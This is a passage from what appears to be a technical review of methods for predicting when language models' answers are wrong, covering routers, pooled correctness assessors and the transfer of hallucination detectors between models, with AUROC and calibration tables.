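| 8 | 73.2 | 69.9 | 70.5 | 70.7 |
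| 16 | 74.6 | 72.6 | 71.9 | 73.1 |
| 32 | 74.9 | 73.6 | 71.8 | 74.3 |
| 64 | 75.0 | 74.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| 40% of each dataset | 76.1 | 76.1 | 74.5 | 75.8 |

Universal Model Routing beat the simple rule only with the largest record. ICL-Router never did, but it was at a disadvantage because it had no access to the images and mostly had far fewer results than the 500 it was designed for. Two other published routers, TRouter and InferenceDynamics, matched the simple rule's score exactly in every row, probably because all three made the same choices.

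RouteFM's lead over the simple rule shrank from 2.6 points with eight results to 0.4 with the largest record. Going from 8 to 64 results improved the simple rule by 3.7 points, more than RouteFM added in any row. It is hard to tell which model is best overall from only a few results, so much of RouteFM's lead there may come from identifying that model more accurately. If so, RouteFM would help the insurance company choose a model but not decide which of the model's answers to check.

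The main results for all three routers measure the quality of the chosen answers, sometimes against cost, and not AUROC or calibration for each added model. *Pinocchio* (2026), an assessor that scores models' responses instead of routing prompts, does measure AUROC for a model left out of its training and reports only a small drop.

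## Pooled training: one model that grades the answers of many

A router has to choose a model before any of them answers, but a company that has already chosen its model can use an assessor that reads the answer. Other models' records are more useful to this kind of assessor, because a wrong date or a miscalculation is an error whichever model made it. After the two-model swap described earlier, Xiao and colleagues trained a single such assessor, the Generalized Correctness Model, on the pooled graded answers of eight models.

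### From borrowed confidence to graded answers

Using one model to supply another's confidence began as a workaround. In 2023, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude did not provide the probabilities of their answers. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) therefore put the same questions to GPT-4 and to Llama 2, an open model. They kept GPT-4's answer but used Llama 2's probability for its own answer as the confidence score, even when the two answers differed.

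Across 12 sets of multiple-choice questions, Llama 2's score predicted GPT-3.5's correctness far better than the confidence GPT-3.5 stated in words (an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.51). The gain was smaller for Claude (0.67 against 0.64) and almost nothing for GPT-4 (0.66 against 0.65). The score does not depend on the target model's answer, so it can only reflect difficulty that the two models share.

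Part of the benefit came simply from breaking ties. GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 on half of all questions, which left those questions tied. When Shrivastava and colleagues mixed in just 0.1% of Llama 2's score, the AUROC for GPT-4 rose to 0.69, higher than with either score alone.

That method involved no training. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, fine-tuned models on graded answers and found that 1,000 were almost as useful as 20,000. To test what such a predictor learns, they made a version of the training data that replaced the target model's answers with wrong ones but kept the original grades. A predictor trained on this data can learn which questions the target tends to get wrong, but not how to recognise a right answer. It worked surprisingly well, though clearly worse than a predictor trained on the real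 answers, so both kinds of information matter.

Kapoor and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B predicted the correctness of LLaMA-2 7B better than LLaMA-2 7B did itself. They concluded that one strong model could predict correctness for many others, given a small set of graded answers from each. But they trained a separate predictor for each target and did not try pooling the targets' records.

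### One assessor for eight models

The Generalized Correctness Model is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B. Its eight target models come from Alibaba, Meta and Google and have between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Each contributed close to 10,000 graded answers to MMLU questions, for a total of about 80,000.

Each training example contains the target model's name, the question and the target's full answer, followed by an instruction to reply "yes" if the answer is correct and "no" if it isn't. The assessor is trained only on that one-word reply. Xiao and colleagues score a new answer by the probability the assessor gives to "yes". Scoring takes about an eighth of a second per answer.

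For comparison, they trained eight single-model assessors, each a copy of Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on one target's answers. They tested all the assessors on the same 3,500 or so questions, none of which had been used to train any assessor. The table shows AUROC.

| Target model | Single-model assessor | Pooled assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.864 | 0.894 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.848 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.835 | 0.867 |
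| Llama3.1-8B | 0.857 | 0.890 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.811 | 0.865 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.806 | 0.844 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.803 | 0.849 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.776 | 0.840 |

Pooling improved the AUROC for every target, by 0.041 on average. It also raised the assessor's accuracy by an average of 2.22 percentage points, to 82.9%. Calibration was already good and barely changed, with an average ECE of 0.024 against 0.026.

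The largest gains were for Qwen2.5-72B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3-70B. A likely reason is that strong models make few mistakes for an assessor to learn from. Qwen2.5-72B gets 83.5% of MMLU right, so 10,000 of its answers contain only about 1,650 mistakes, and pooled training can add mistakes from weaker models. Both kinds of assessor were still generally worse at judging the larger models, as one would expect when the assessor has only 8 billion parameters.

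The results were similar on TriviaQA, where pooling raised the average AUROC from 0.869 to 0.901. Pooling also helped when the targets had to turn questions into SQL database queries. With six targets in the pool, AUROC on this task rose from 0.838 to 0.891 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.901 to 0.929 for Llama3.1-8B.

### Eight times as many examples

The pooled assessor has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from eight times as many graded answers as each rival. Every assessor goes through its data once, so the pooled one also trains for eight times as long. To check the effect of training time, Xiao and colleagues trained both kinds of assessor for Llama3.1-8B until they began to overfit. The table again shows AUROC.

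| Assessor | One pass through the data | Trained until overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Single-model | 0.857 | 0.894 |
| Pooled | 0.890 | 0.912 |

Longer training improved the single-model assessor by 0.037, more than pooling had added. Pooling still helped, but its advantage shrank from 0.033 to 0.018, and the pooled assessor now had the higher ECE (0.035 against 0.023). If the other targets behave like this one, around half of the published gain comes from the shorter training of the single-model assessors.

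Another of the paper's experiments suggests the same. The researchers normally used batches of 16 examples, updating the model's weights after each batch. Reducing the batch size to one gave 16 times as many updates on the same data, and raised the share of answers that the single-model assessor for Qwen2.5-7B classified correctly from 79.2% to 81.0%. The pooled assessor reached 81.6%. However, the smaller batches made calibration much worse, raising the ECE from 0.025 to 0.146.

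In both experiments, the two kinds of assessor are trained on different amounts of data. A stricter test would train a pooled assessor on 1,250 answers from each of the eight models, or 10,000 in total. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the variety of models helps or whether any additional graded answers would do as well. Pooling 15 models' records did not improve the universal assessor that Zhou and colleagues built from demand ratings, perhaps because each single-model assessor already had enough data for such a simple method.

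For a company that already has old models' graded answers on file, the advantage is real in either case.

If the company can't train an assessor, it can put past results into the prompt of an untrained one. Xiao and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the five most similar past questions, with the target's answers and their grades. This raised its AUROC on Gemma3-27B's answers from 0.725 to 0.796, still well below the pooled assessor's 0.865. Each prediction took about 20 times as long. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not benefit from the examples. This method also needs a graded record from the target.

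### Models absent from training

The main concern with a pooled assessor is whether it works on models it wasn't trained on. Xiao and colleagues tested this with new questions on two held-out models: Phi-3-mini, a small model from Microsoft, and Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model.

| Target model | Assessor | Graded answers from the target | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Pooled | 0 | 0.876 | 0.017 |
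| Phi-3-mini | Single-model | About 10,000 | 0.853 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3-32B | Pooled | 0 | 0.877 | 0.029 |
| Qwen3-32B | Single-model | About 10,000 | 0.876 | 0.022 |

With no grades from the target, the pooled assessor beat a single-model assessor on Phi-3-mini and tied with one on Qwen3-32B. Its probabilities were also accurate without correction. This is the result the company hopes for, but the single-model assessors had again trained for only one pass. If longer training had improved them as much as it improved the one for Llama3.1-8B, they would have beaten the pooled assessor as it stood. Two models are also a small sample, and five of the eight models in the training pool came from the same developer as Qwen3-32B.

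*Pinocchio* reports a wider and more recent test. Its assessor, also a fine-tuned Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, learned from 32,419 graded answers to questions from 20 benchmarks, 11 of which include images. The answers came from seven models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. AUROC was 0.862 on new questions answered by these models. It averaged 0.814 on 13 held-out models from eight organisations, ranging from 0.783 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.863 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was 0.804 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the assessor was trained.

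These figures combine many benchmarks, which makes prediction easier. When AUROC is calculated separately for each benchmark, the average for the training models falls from 0.863 to 0.793, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it is only 0.653. The insurance company should expect scores closer to these per-benchmark ones.

The choice of models in the training pool made a large difference. The table shows the average AUROC for eleven held-out models as the researchers added weaker models to the pool.

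| Models in the training pool | Graded answers | AUROC on held-out models |
|---|---|---|
| Four strong models | 19,505 | 0.649 |
| The same and GPT-5-mini | 24,089 | 0.778 |
| The same, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 | 32,419 | 0.814 |

Adding GPT-5-mini increased the amount of data by less than a quarter, which can hardly explain a gain of 0.129. In a separate test, training on 5,000 examples achieved 96% of the performance of training on the full data. An assessor trained only on strong models had apparently not learned what weaker models' mistakes look like. Several of the held-out models were small and older, so the experiment is weaker evidence on whether weak models' records help to assess the next leading model.

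An earlier experiment with only GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 gives a rough idea of how much it helps to train an assessor on the target's own record. Assessors trained on one of these models had an average AUROC of about 0.71 on the other two. Training on two models and testing on the third raised this to 0.843, and training on all three raised it to 0.878. So leaving out the target lowered AUROC by 0.035 when the pool contained two other models. The amount of training data also grew at each step, so these differences are not due to the variety of models alone.

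Calibration carried over less well than ranking. On four held-out open models, including Mistral-7B, the ECE was between 0.213 and 0.296, roughly ten times what Xiao and colleagues found for their assessor. The training pool is again the likely cause, since most of *Pinocchio*'s training models are far stronger than Mistral-7B, whereas the Generalized Correctness Model learned from models of many sizes. After the researchers fitted a correction to 100 graded answers from each new model, the average ECE fell from 0.259 to 0.058 with isotonic regression and to 0.076 with Platt scaling. The correction therefore removed most of the error in level, as the Rasch model would predict for an assessor whose ranking still holds.

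### Knowing the answer or knowing the model

An answer-reading assessor can succeed in two ways. It may contain enough knowledge to judge whether an answer is right, in which case it hardly matters which model wrote the answer, or it may have learned which questions a particular model gets wrong and how that model writes when it is wrong. To separate these, Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input and trained new assessors on what remained. The table shows AUROC for Llama3.1-8B, whose name was always part of the input.

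| Input | Single-model assessor | Pooled assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and the letter of the chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

The question alone gives the pooled assessor 72% of its final improvement over guessing. Adding the chosen option raises the score by 0.071, because the assessor can then compare that option with what it learned in training. The full text adds another 0.038. Xiao and colleagues attribute this gain to phrasing, such as whether the target writes "I believe the answer is 4" or just "4". But the full text often includes the target's reasoning too, and the assessor could also use errors in that reasoning to predict whether the answer is wrong.

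Pooling helped prompt-only assessors most, with a gain of 0.046. These assessors are given only the question and have no answer to check, so the gain must come from learning which questions are hard. Other models' records evidently help with that. Here too the single-model assessor had trained for less time, so part of the gain may disappear with longer training.

Knowledge of the right answers played a smaller role in *Pinocchio*. A 0.8-billion-parameter version of the assessor did as well as the 8-billion-parameter one (0.861 against 0.859), although the smaller one was tested only on text. A model that small is unlikely to know the answers to questions that Claude Opus 5 gets wrong. Blanking out the question lowered AUROC only from 0.863 to 0.805. Some of the remaining predictive power must come from the benchmark's name, which was still in the input, but much of it probably comes from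 how the answer is written. Adding or removing words like "maybe" changed AUROC by less than 0.02, so obvious signs of doubt don't explain it.

It is unclear what the assessor responds to. That is a risk for a company that changes models, because the next model may write differently when it is wrong.

*Pinocchio* also includes a version of the disagreement test, using 397 questions that at least one training model got right and at least one got wrong. Within each question, the answer-reading assessor reached an average AUROC of 0.726, while a prompt-only assessor without a profile can only score 0.5. Even when an answer carried the wrong model's name, the assessor's scores tracked whether the answer was correct (AUROC 0.705). Reading the answer therefore lets an assessor exceed the agreement ceiling, as the theory suggests.

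### What the name adds, and how reward models differ

The target model's name contributes little to the ranking. Xiao and colleagues removed it from the version that receives the question and the chosen option but not the full answer, whose style might reveal which model wrote it. The share of answers classified correctly fell from 78.9% to 76.3%, but AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. In *Pinocchio*, removing the name lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.850, partly because those figures pool strong and weak target models.

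The large drop in accuracy, with almost no change in AUROC, is consistent with the name mainly setting the level of the predictions. But in that case the ECE should also have risen, and it stayed at 0.034. Training randomness probably doesn't explain the drop in accuracy, because retraining the main assessors with a different random seed changed their accuracy by no more than 0.2 points. The errors in level may have changed direction without changing in size.

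Without the name of the model that wrote each answer, the pooled assessor is close to a reward model, which developers use to score a language model's answers during training. Reward models that score correctness also learn from graded answers, but their developers leave out the name so that an answer can't earn a high score just because it came from a good model. An assessor can use the name because its purpose is to predict errors, not to encourage better answers.

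Xiao and colleagues argue that this difference matters most on questions too hard for the assessor. A reward model that can't determine whether an answer is right performs at chance, but an assessor can still use the target's record. As evidence, they note that their pooled assessor was 22 percentage points above random guessing when it saw only the question. Random guessing is too low a baseline, since always predicting success would score 78.8% on Gemma3-27B. The AUROC of 0.781 is better evidence for the argument.

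The paper does not test a reward model directly. The closest substitute is the assessor that isn't given the name of the model that wrote the answer, and its AUROC was only 0.005 lower. So a calibrated reward model trained on correctness might do nearly as well on questions like those in MMLU. The name could matter more on problems the assessor can't solve, but this is untested.

A new model's name doesn't help predict its errors, so *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) uses a short record of the model's behaviour instead. The model sorts texts into categories after reading some labelled examples in its prompt. A calibrator, trained on several models and datasets, compares the probabilities the model gives on those examples with the correct labels and uses the result to correct the model's confidence on the next text. Because the examples are already labelled,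 this requires no additional grading. The paper reports that the calibrator works on new models, but the method applies only to classification and needs the model's output probabilities.

### Training on one model's answers and judging another's

An alternative to pooling is to train an assessor on a single model's answers in the hope that it works for others. Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) tried this with answers to TriviaQA in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*. Their detector is a language model with fixed weights. It reads the question and the answer along with a few trained input vectors, typically three to five. A linear classifier then estimates from one of the detector's hidden states whether the answer is wrong. Because the method doesn't need the hidden states of the model being graded, that model can be closed.

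The detectors built on Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had AUROCs of 0.793, 0.856 and 0.868 on answers from their own models. Without the extra vectors, the AUROCs were between 0.755 and 0.766. Mrykhin and Malykh then tested each detector on the other models' answers and added a detector built on Google's Gemma 3 12B.

Each detector generally did best on answers from the model it was built on. But for any given model's answers, the best detector was usually the one built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. The small detectors did worse on answers from stronger models but remained usable. So the detector's size mattered more than whether it was built on the model that wrote the answers, which agrees with the swap experiments.

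Each detector may have done better on its own model because it had trained only on that model's answers and become familiar with them, so the better results are not clear evidence of self-knowledge. Testing this would require training two detectors on the same target's answers. The results do suggest that training on a single model leaves a detector partly specialized to that model's answers, which is a reason to pool answers from several models.

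### A new dataset costs more than a new model

Xiao and colleagues found that their assessor worked better on new models than on new kinds of questions. They applied the pooled assessor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA, where the model answering the questions has no options to choose from. That model was already in the training pool.

| Assessor, tested on TriviaQA | Answers classified correctly | AUROC | ECE |
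|---|---|---|---|
| Single-model, trained on TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.895 | 0.023 |
| Pooled, trained on MMLU | 82.8% | 0.896 | 0.105 |
| The same, corrected with 5% of TriviaQA | 84.4% | 0.896 | 0.031 |

The ranking carried over completely, but the probabilities were off by more than 10 percentage points on average, compared with less than 3 for the two held-out models. Post-hoc calibration removed most of the error, but it required graded answers from the new dataset, whereas the held-out models needed none. Training on both datasets at once also helped. For Llama3.1-8B, it raised AUROC from 0.890 to 0.898 on MMLU and from 0.905 to 0.910 on TriviaQA, though the ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.029 to 0.046.

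TriviaQA is a fairly mild test, since both datasets mostly test knowledge. Mrykhin and Malykh made a bigger change by training on two of three datasets and testing on the third. With Gemma 3 12B as both target and detector, AUROC was 0.625 on TriviaQA, 0.527 on medical exam questions and 0.516 on school mathematics problems. No correction can help when the ranking is that close to chance. The same method had worked across models on a single dataset, so here a new kind of question was clearly a greater obstacle than a new model.

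*Pinocchio*'s results suggest the opposite. With five benchmarks at a time left out of training, the average AUROC was 0.875 on those benchmarks and 0.877 on the ones that remained. New models, by contrast, lowered AUROC from 0.862 to 0.814 and needed a correction. With 15 varied benchmarks still in training, a new one is probably similar to at least one of them. The same reasoning explains why a weak model is hard to judge after training on mostly strong ones. Whether the training data include anything similar seems to matter more than whether the model or the questions are new.

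The insurance company can therefore prepare for the provider's next model change by keeping graded answers to its own questions from every model it has used, including weak ones, so that only the model will be new to the assessor.

### How many answers a company could accept

Xiao and colleagues measured the practical benefit by comparing how many of Llama3-70B's answers a user could accept while keeping the error rate among them to 5%. Llama3-70B gets 78.3% of MMLU right, so accepting every answer would give an error rate of nearly 22%. The pooled assessor increased the share of answers a user could accept by 10.8% compared with the single-model assessor, and by 30.0% compared with the model's own confidence, which was a weak baseline with an AUROC of only 0.584.

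Users can accept far fewer answers when the questions are harder. On *Pinocchio*'s benchmarks, where models were right about half the time, a user who tolerated 5% errors could accept 14% to 21% of the answers, depending on the target model, and one who tolerated 10% could accept 27% to 35%. These target models were all in the training pool, and the researchers used graded answers to find the cut-offs. A company with a new model would have to collect graded answers first.

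## Transfer tests of detectors that read hidden states or token probabilities

A pooled assessor can read any model's answers, but a detector that uses one model's internal signals may not work on another model. The two main signals are hidden states and token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to every token that could come next. Most of these detectors look for "hallucinations", which in most of the tests below means wrong answers.

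### How to read a transfer matrix

To find out whether a detector trained on one model works on others, researchers train a detector on each source model, test it on every target model, and record the results in a transfer matrix. *Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) includes the matrix below, which gives the AUROC of GURI, a detector that uses token probabilities, on HotpotQA questions that the models answered from memory.

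| Detector trained on | Tested on Gemma-4-12B | Tested on Llama-3.2-3B | Tested on Ministral-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.848 | 0.644 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.749 | 0.873 | 0.689 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.740 | 0.497 | 0.788 |

On the diagonal, source and target are the same model. The loss from a transfer is the gap between a result and the diagonal entry in the same column. Gemma's detector scores 0.750 on Ministral, where Ministral's own detector scores 0.788, so the loss is 0.038. Comparing 0.750 with the 0.848 that Gemma's detector scores on Gemma itself would overstate the loss as almost 0.1, because Ministral's errors are harder to detect. Transfer can also work much better in one direction than in the other. Llama's detector does moderately well on Ministral, but Ministral's detector is no better than guessing on Llama.

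In the swap experiments, an external probe was trained on the target's graded answers. Off the diagonal of this matrix, the detector has seen no grades from the target, like the insurance company's old assessor on the day the provider changes the model. A stricter test is to train the detector on several source models, none from the target's family, since two versions of Llama may resemble each other more than either resembles Qwen.

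### Why hidden states do not carry over directly

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) first tested how well three standard hidden-state detectors transfer between the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama, Qwen and Ministral. The data combined up to 1,000 examples from each of seven benchmarks. All three detectors worked well when tested on the model they were trained on, but dropped almost to chance on the other models, even though the three models' hidden states have the same length.

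A detector trained on one model can fail on another whose hidden states are the same size, because the numbers in them can mean different things. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. In model A, the first is high when the answer is wrong, and the second depends on the answer's length. In model B, the order is reversed. A detector trained on A relies on the first number, so on B it ranks the answers by length. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, and nothing in the training of two separate models makes their positions correspond.

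In their main experiment, Deng and colleagues used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They stretched all hidden states to a common length, then trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third. Four ordinary detectors averaged between 0.498 and 0.518 AUROC, which is about chance. The same detectors stayed well above chance when the researchers kept the model and changed the benchmark. This means the detectors had learned to recognize errors, but only in the hidden-state coordinates of the models they were trained on.

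### Relations instead of coordinates

Although two models' coordinates differ, the distances between their hidden states may still match. If one model's space is a rotated copy of the other's, then for any two hidden states h₁ and h₂ and the rotation R,

‖Rh₁ − Rh₂‖ = ‖h₁ − h₂‖

Deng and colleagues measured how much structure real models share, since they are not rotated copies of each other. For each of 5,000 questions, they found the ten most similar examples according to each of two models and counted how many appeared on both lists. Raw hidden states gave an overlap of 3 to 11%, well above the roughly 0.2% expected by chance. Even so, a detector trained on one model's raw states scored only 0.47 to 0.52 on another.

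The researchers then built features from the distance between two tokens' hidden states, with the value reduced for tokens far apart in the text. The overlap rose to between 17 and 30%, and AUROC on the new model rose to between 0.62 and 0.67. Features that also covered different layers and different blocks of coordinates raised AUROC to between 0.69 and 0.73. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much their meanings differ, reached about 0.75 in the same test without any training.

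CHORD learns which relations matter, instead of using a fixed formula:

1. It spreads each hidden state's numbers evenly over a longer vector, with zeros in the gaps, and cuts this vector into blocks.
2. Each combination of a layer, a token and a block becomes a point in a network, and every point has a link to every other.
3. A small neural network describes each link by how far apart its two points are in layer, token and block, and by how similar their contents are.
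4. An attention mechanism passes information along the links and merges all the points into one vector, from which CHORD estimates the probability that the answer is right.

To imitate a change of model, CHORD's training holds out one source model at each step as a stand-in for the unseen target. It tries out updates on the remaining models and favours those that also improve its predictions for the held-out one. This should make CHORD rely less on the quirks of any single source.

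The table shows AUROC for each held-out model, averaged over the seven benchmarks. InterrogateLLM was the best method that needs no training. It reconstructs the question from the answer and flags the answer as suspect if the reconstruction doesn't match the original question.

| Held-out model | Best ordinary detector | InterrogateLLM | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.521 | 0.707 | 0.794 |
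| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.521 | 0.716 | 0.806 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.523 | 0.737 | 0.830 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.511 | 0.709 | 0.803 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.521 | 0.715 | 0.808 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.522 | 0.717 | 0.809 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.518 | 0.709 | 0.788 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.509 | 0.711 | 0.796 |

CHORD had the highest AUROC in all 56 combinations of model and benchmark. Each AUROC covers one model and one benchmark, so differences in average accuracy between models can't inflate it. The lead was largest on tasks that require calling software tools (0.856 against 0.742) and smallest on short programs (0.734 against 0.694), which count as right only if they run correctly.

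Both parts of the method are necessary. Average AUROC fell from 0.804 to 0.708 without the attention to relations, and to 0.727 without the held-out model during training. InterrogateLLM averaged 0.715, so with either part missing, graded answers from several source models gave little or no advantage over it.

It is less clear why CHORD works. The simple features are weighted averages of hidden states, and only the weights come from distances. If one model's space were a rotated copy of another's, the weights would stay the same but the averages would rotate. A detector trained on one model's averages should then fail on the other's, as it does with raw hidden states. CHORD's points also contain the original coordinates, so its success can't be due only to rotation preserving distances.

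The main comparison also lacks a CHORD trained on the target model's own answers, which would show how much a company could gain by grading those answers. It is unclear whether hidden states are worth the effort when the model is new. Xiao and colleagues' pooled assessor reached about 0.88 on two held-out models without using hidden states, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison.

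### Translating one model's hidden states into another's

If the coordinates of two models' hidden states don't match, one can try to learn a translation between them. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) did this in *HalluWord* for models that answer questions about images. Their detector marks the words in an answer that the image contradicts or does not support. They trained it on the hidden states of one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and then froze it.

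LLaVA processed the answers that each new model had written, which gave two hidden states for every word, one from each model. Ridge regression, the penalised linear method used earlier to predict task difficulty, then learned to translate the new model's hidden states into LLaVA's. This training requires many answers from the new model, but nobody has to grade them. The frozen detector then works on the translated states, so LLaVA is no longer needed.

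The results below are F1 scores, in percent. F1 combines the share of marked words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that the detector marks. The "uncertainty" column gives the best of three simple scores based on the new model's token probabilities. The detector trained on the target has nearly the same design as the translated one.

| New model | Uncertainty | Detector from LLaVA, translated | Detector trained on the target | Gemini-3.8-Flash |
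|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 28.1 | 53.0 | 55.2 | 68.1 |
| InternVL2-4B | 26.4 | 55.6 | 58.0 | 67.1 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 17.6 | 42.1 | 54.1 | 65.2 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 22.9 | 47.2 | 53.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.8 | 47.8 | not given | 63.9 |

Translation did nearly as well as graded answers would have for the first two models, but fell 12 points short for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Some of this gap may come from the cut-off, which the researchers set on LLaVA's answers and kept for every target. F1 depends on the cut-off, so these figures can't show whether the detector ranked answers less accurately or merely gave scores that were too high or too low.

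The results in the last column are a reason for caution about building such a detector. Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, which had no training for the task and was given only the image, the question and the answer, beat every detector trained on the target's hidden states. An OpenAI model did slightly better, but it had helped to label the data, so Gemini's result is better evidence. These targets are small, though, and a strong outside model would have less of an advantage over a target as capable as itself.

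One can also avoid translation by running the other model's text through the model the detector was built on and reading the hidden states there. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues did this in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), with probes trained to detect invented names and other false details in long answers. Across five models, the area under the curve was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result on the probe's own model. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B did about as well when trained on text by Llama-3.1-8B as when trained on Mistral's own text.

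Probes used this way are answer-reading assessors, like Mrykhin and Malykh's detectors. They don't use the target's own hidden states, which added little in the swap experiments.

### Token probabilities: the same format, but not the same meaning

Token probabilities should transfer between models more easily than hidden states. They range from 0 to 1 in every language model, and a low probability suggests uncertainty in all of them, so a detector can use them without resizing them or mapping them from one model to another.

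LOS-Net, an earlier detector by some of the researchers behind GURI, uses only token probabilities. For each token of an answer, it receives the probabilities of the ten most likely candidates, in order, and the probability of the token that the model actually wrote. A small neural network processes the whole sequence. Goldshtein and colleagues tested both detectors on three models and three sets of questions. For each set, they tested the detector trained on each model on the other two models, for a total of 18 transfers for each method. The table shows the average AUROC.

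| Method | Trained on the target | Trained on another model |
|---|---|---|
| LOS-Net | 0.735 | 0.570 |
| GURI | 0.799 | 0.692 |
| Target's own confidence | 0.602 | |

LOS-Net transferred poorly despite the common format. After a change of model, it did worse on average than the target model's own confidence, measured by a simple summary of its token probabilities, and it beat this summary in only 7 of the 18 transfers. The same probability can mean different things in different models. One model may give 95% to nearly everything it writes, right or wrong, while another gives 70% to answers that are usually correct. A detector trained on the second model would rate nearly all of the first model's answers as likely to be correct.

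Probabilities also don't show whether a model's uncertainty is about the answer or only its wording. Suppose the insurance company's model is about to state whether a policy pays for a burst pipe. If it gives 50% to "covered" and 45% to "excluded", there is serious doubt about the answer. If the second word were "insured" instead, both words would mean the same thing, but LOS-Net would receive identical input.

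GURI adds the identity of each candidate token. Because models split text into tokens differently, it splits every candidate again with a single tokenizer, from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, and gives each piece a fixed vector of random numbers, so a given string is represented the same way whichever model proposed it. Replacing the random vectors with ones that reflect the meaning of words lowered AUROC in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The useful vectors were those for the candidates that the model did not write, since a version with only those vectors did as well as the full detector or slightly better.

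The transferred GURI beat the target's own confidence in 17 of the 18 transfers. It beat a LOS-Net trained on the target in only five, four of them on a set of questions that came with a passage containing the answer. It always lost to a GURI trained on the target, by 0.03 to 0.38. Patterns in the tokens one model considers evidently help predict other models' errors, but training on graded answers from the target still adds about 0.11 on average.

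The worst case is the transfer from Ministral to Llama in the matrix above. Goldshtein and colleagues checked that the token codes had loaded properly and found no other explanation. A company could not have predicted this failure from the results on the other two sets of questions, where the same pair of models gave 0.731 and 0.683.

The target model's own confidence may also be a weaker baseline than it should be. The open models had to keep writing to 100 tokens, even after finishing their answers, and both the detectors and the confidence score used all of this text. A correct name followed by 90 tokens of unnecessary text could therefore get a low confidence score. The grading has the same flaw, because it counted an answer as right if the correct string appeared anywhere in the 100 tokens.

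The method can be used with some commercial models because it needs only ten candidates per token, which some providers offer. On OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a GURI trained on that model's answers averaged 0.718, compared with 0.674 for LOS-Net. The transfer matrix includes only the three open models, so it is unknown how well a detector trained on open models would work on a commercial one.

### The same measurements for every target

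Transfer should be easier if the measurements don't come from the target model. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) tested such a detector on answers that six models based on supplied documents. The detector uses 33 features for each word, such as whether the word occurs in the document, whether another model classifies the sentence as contradicted by the document, and how improbable the word is according to TinyLlama, a small outside model. A recurrent network then processes the answer in both directions, because invented details tend to span several words.

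With all six models in training, the area under the curve was 0.840. When Itkin left out one model at a time and tested on it, the average was 0.808, and scores ranged from 0.781 for GPT-4 to 0.829 for the largest Llama 2.

This small loss is only a rough estimate, because the 0.840 comes from all six models' answers together, and GPT-4 makes few such errors, which may be hard to detect even for a detector trained on its answers. The task also makes transfer easier, since a detail missing from the document is unsupported whichever model adds it. TinyLlama's surprise was almost useless on its own, at 0.549, and Itkin found that this kind of feature partly reflects a model's style.

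Attention patterns come from inside the target model, but they are shares of a total, so they have the same scale in every model. In *HALMES* (November 2026), Hu, Lu and colleagues used them to predict when a model describing a picture is about to mention an object that isn't there. Their features measure how much attention goes to the image, the prompt and the text written so far. They trained one detector on each of two models, then applied each detector to the other model.

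| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.913 | 86% | 13% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.800 | 83% | 34% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.905 | 87% | 20% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B | 0.857 | 93% | 34% |

An AUROC of 0.80 or 0.86 still looks good, but false alarms rose to about a third of correct mentions. If the insurance company's assessor behaved like this after a change of model, staff would have to check about 340 of every 1,000 correct answers instead of 130 or 200.

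On InternVL, the transferred detector caught more errors than InternVL's own but also raised more false alarms. Its cut-off was therefore at least part of the problem, and a small number of graded answers could correct it. On Qwen, the transferred detector caught fewer errors than Qwen's own and still raised more false alarms. Changing the cut-off can't bring it up to the level of Qwen's own detector, because its ranking of answers is worse.

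Of the 1,156 features, 1,152 each describe a single attention head, one of the many small units that determine which earlier tokens a model uses. The coordinate problem applies here too, because a head in one model has no counterpart at the same position in another. When Hu and colleagues kept only the four features that average over all heads, detectors tested on their own model still reached 0.789 and 0.817. Detectors using those four might lose less performance in a transfer, but the transfer test used only the full set.

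### Changing the subject instead of the model

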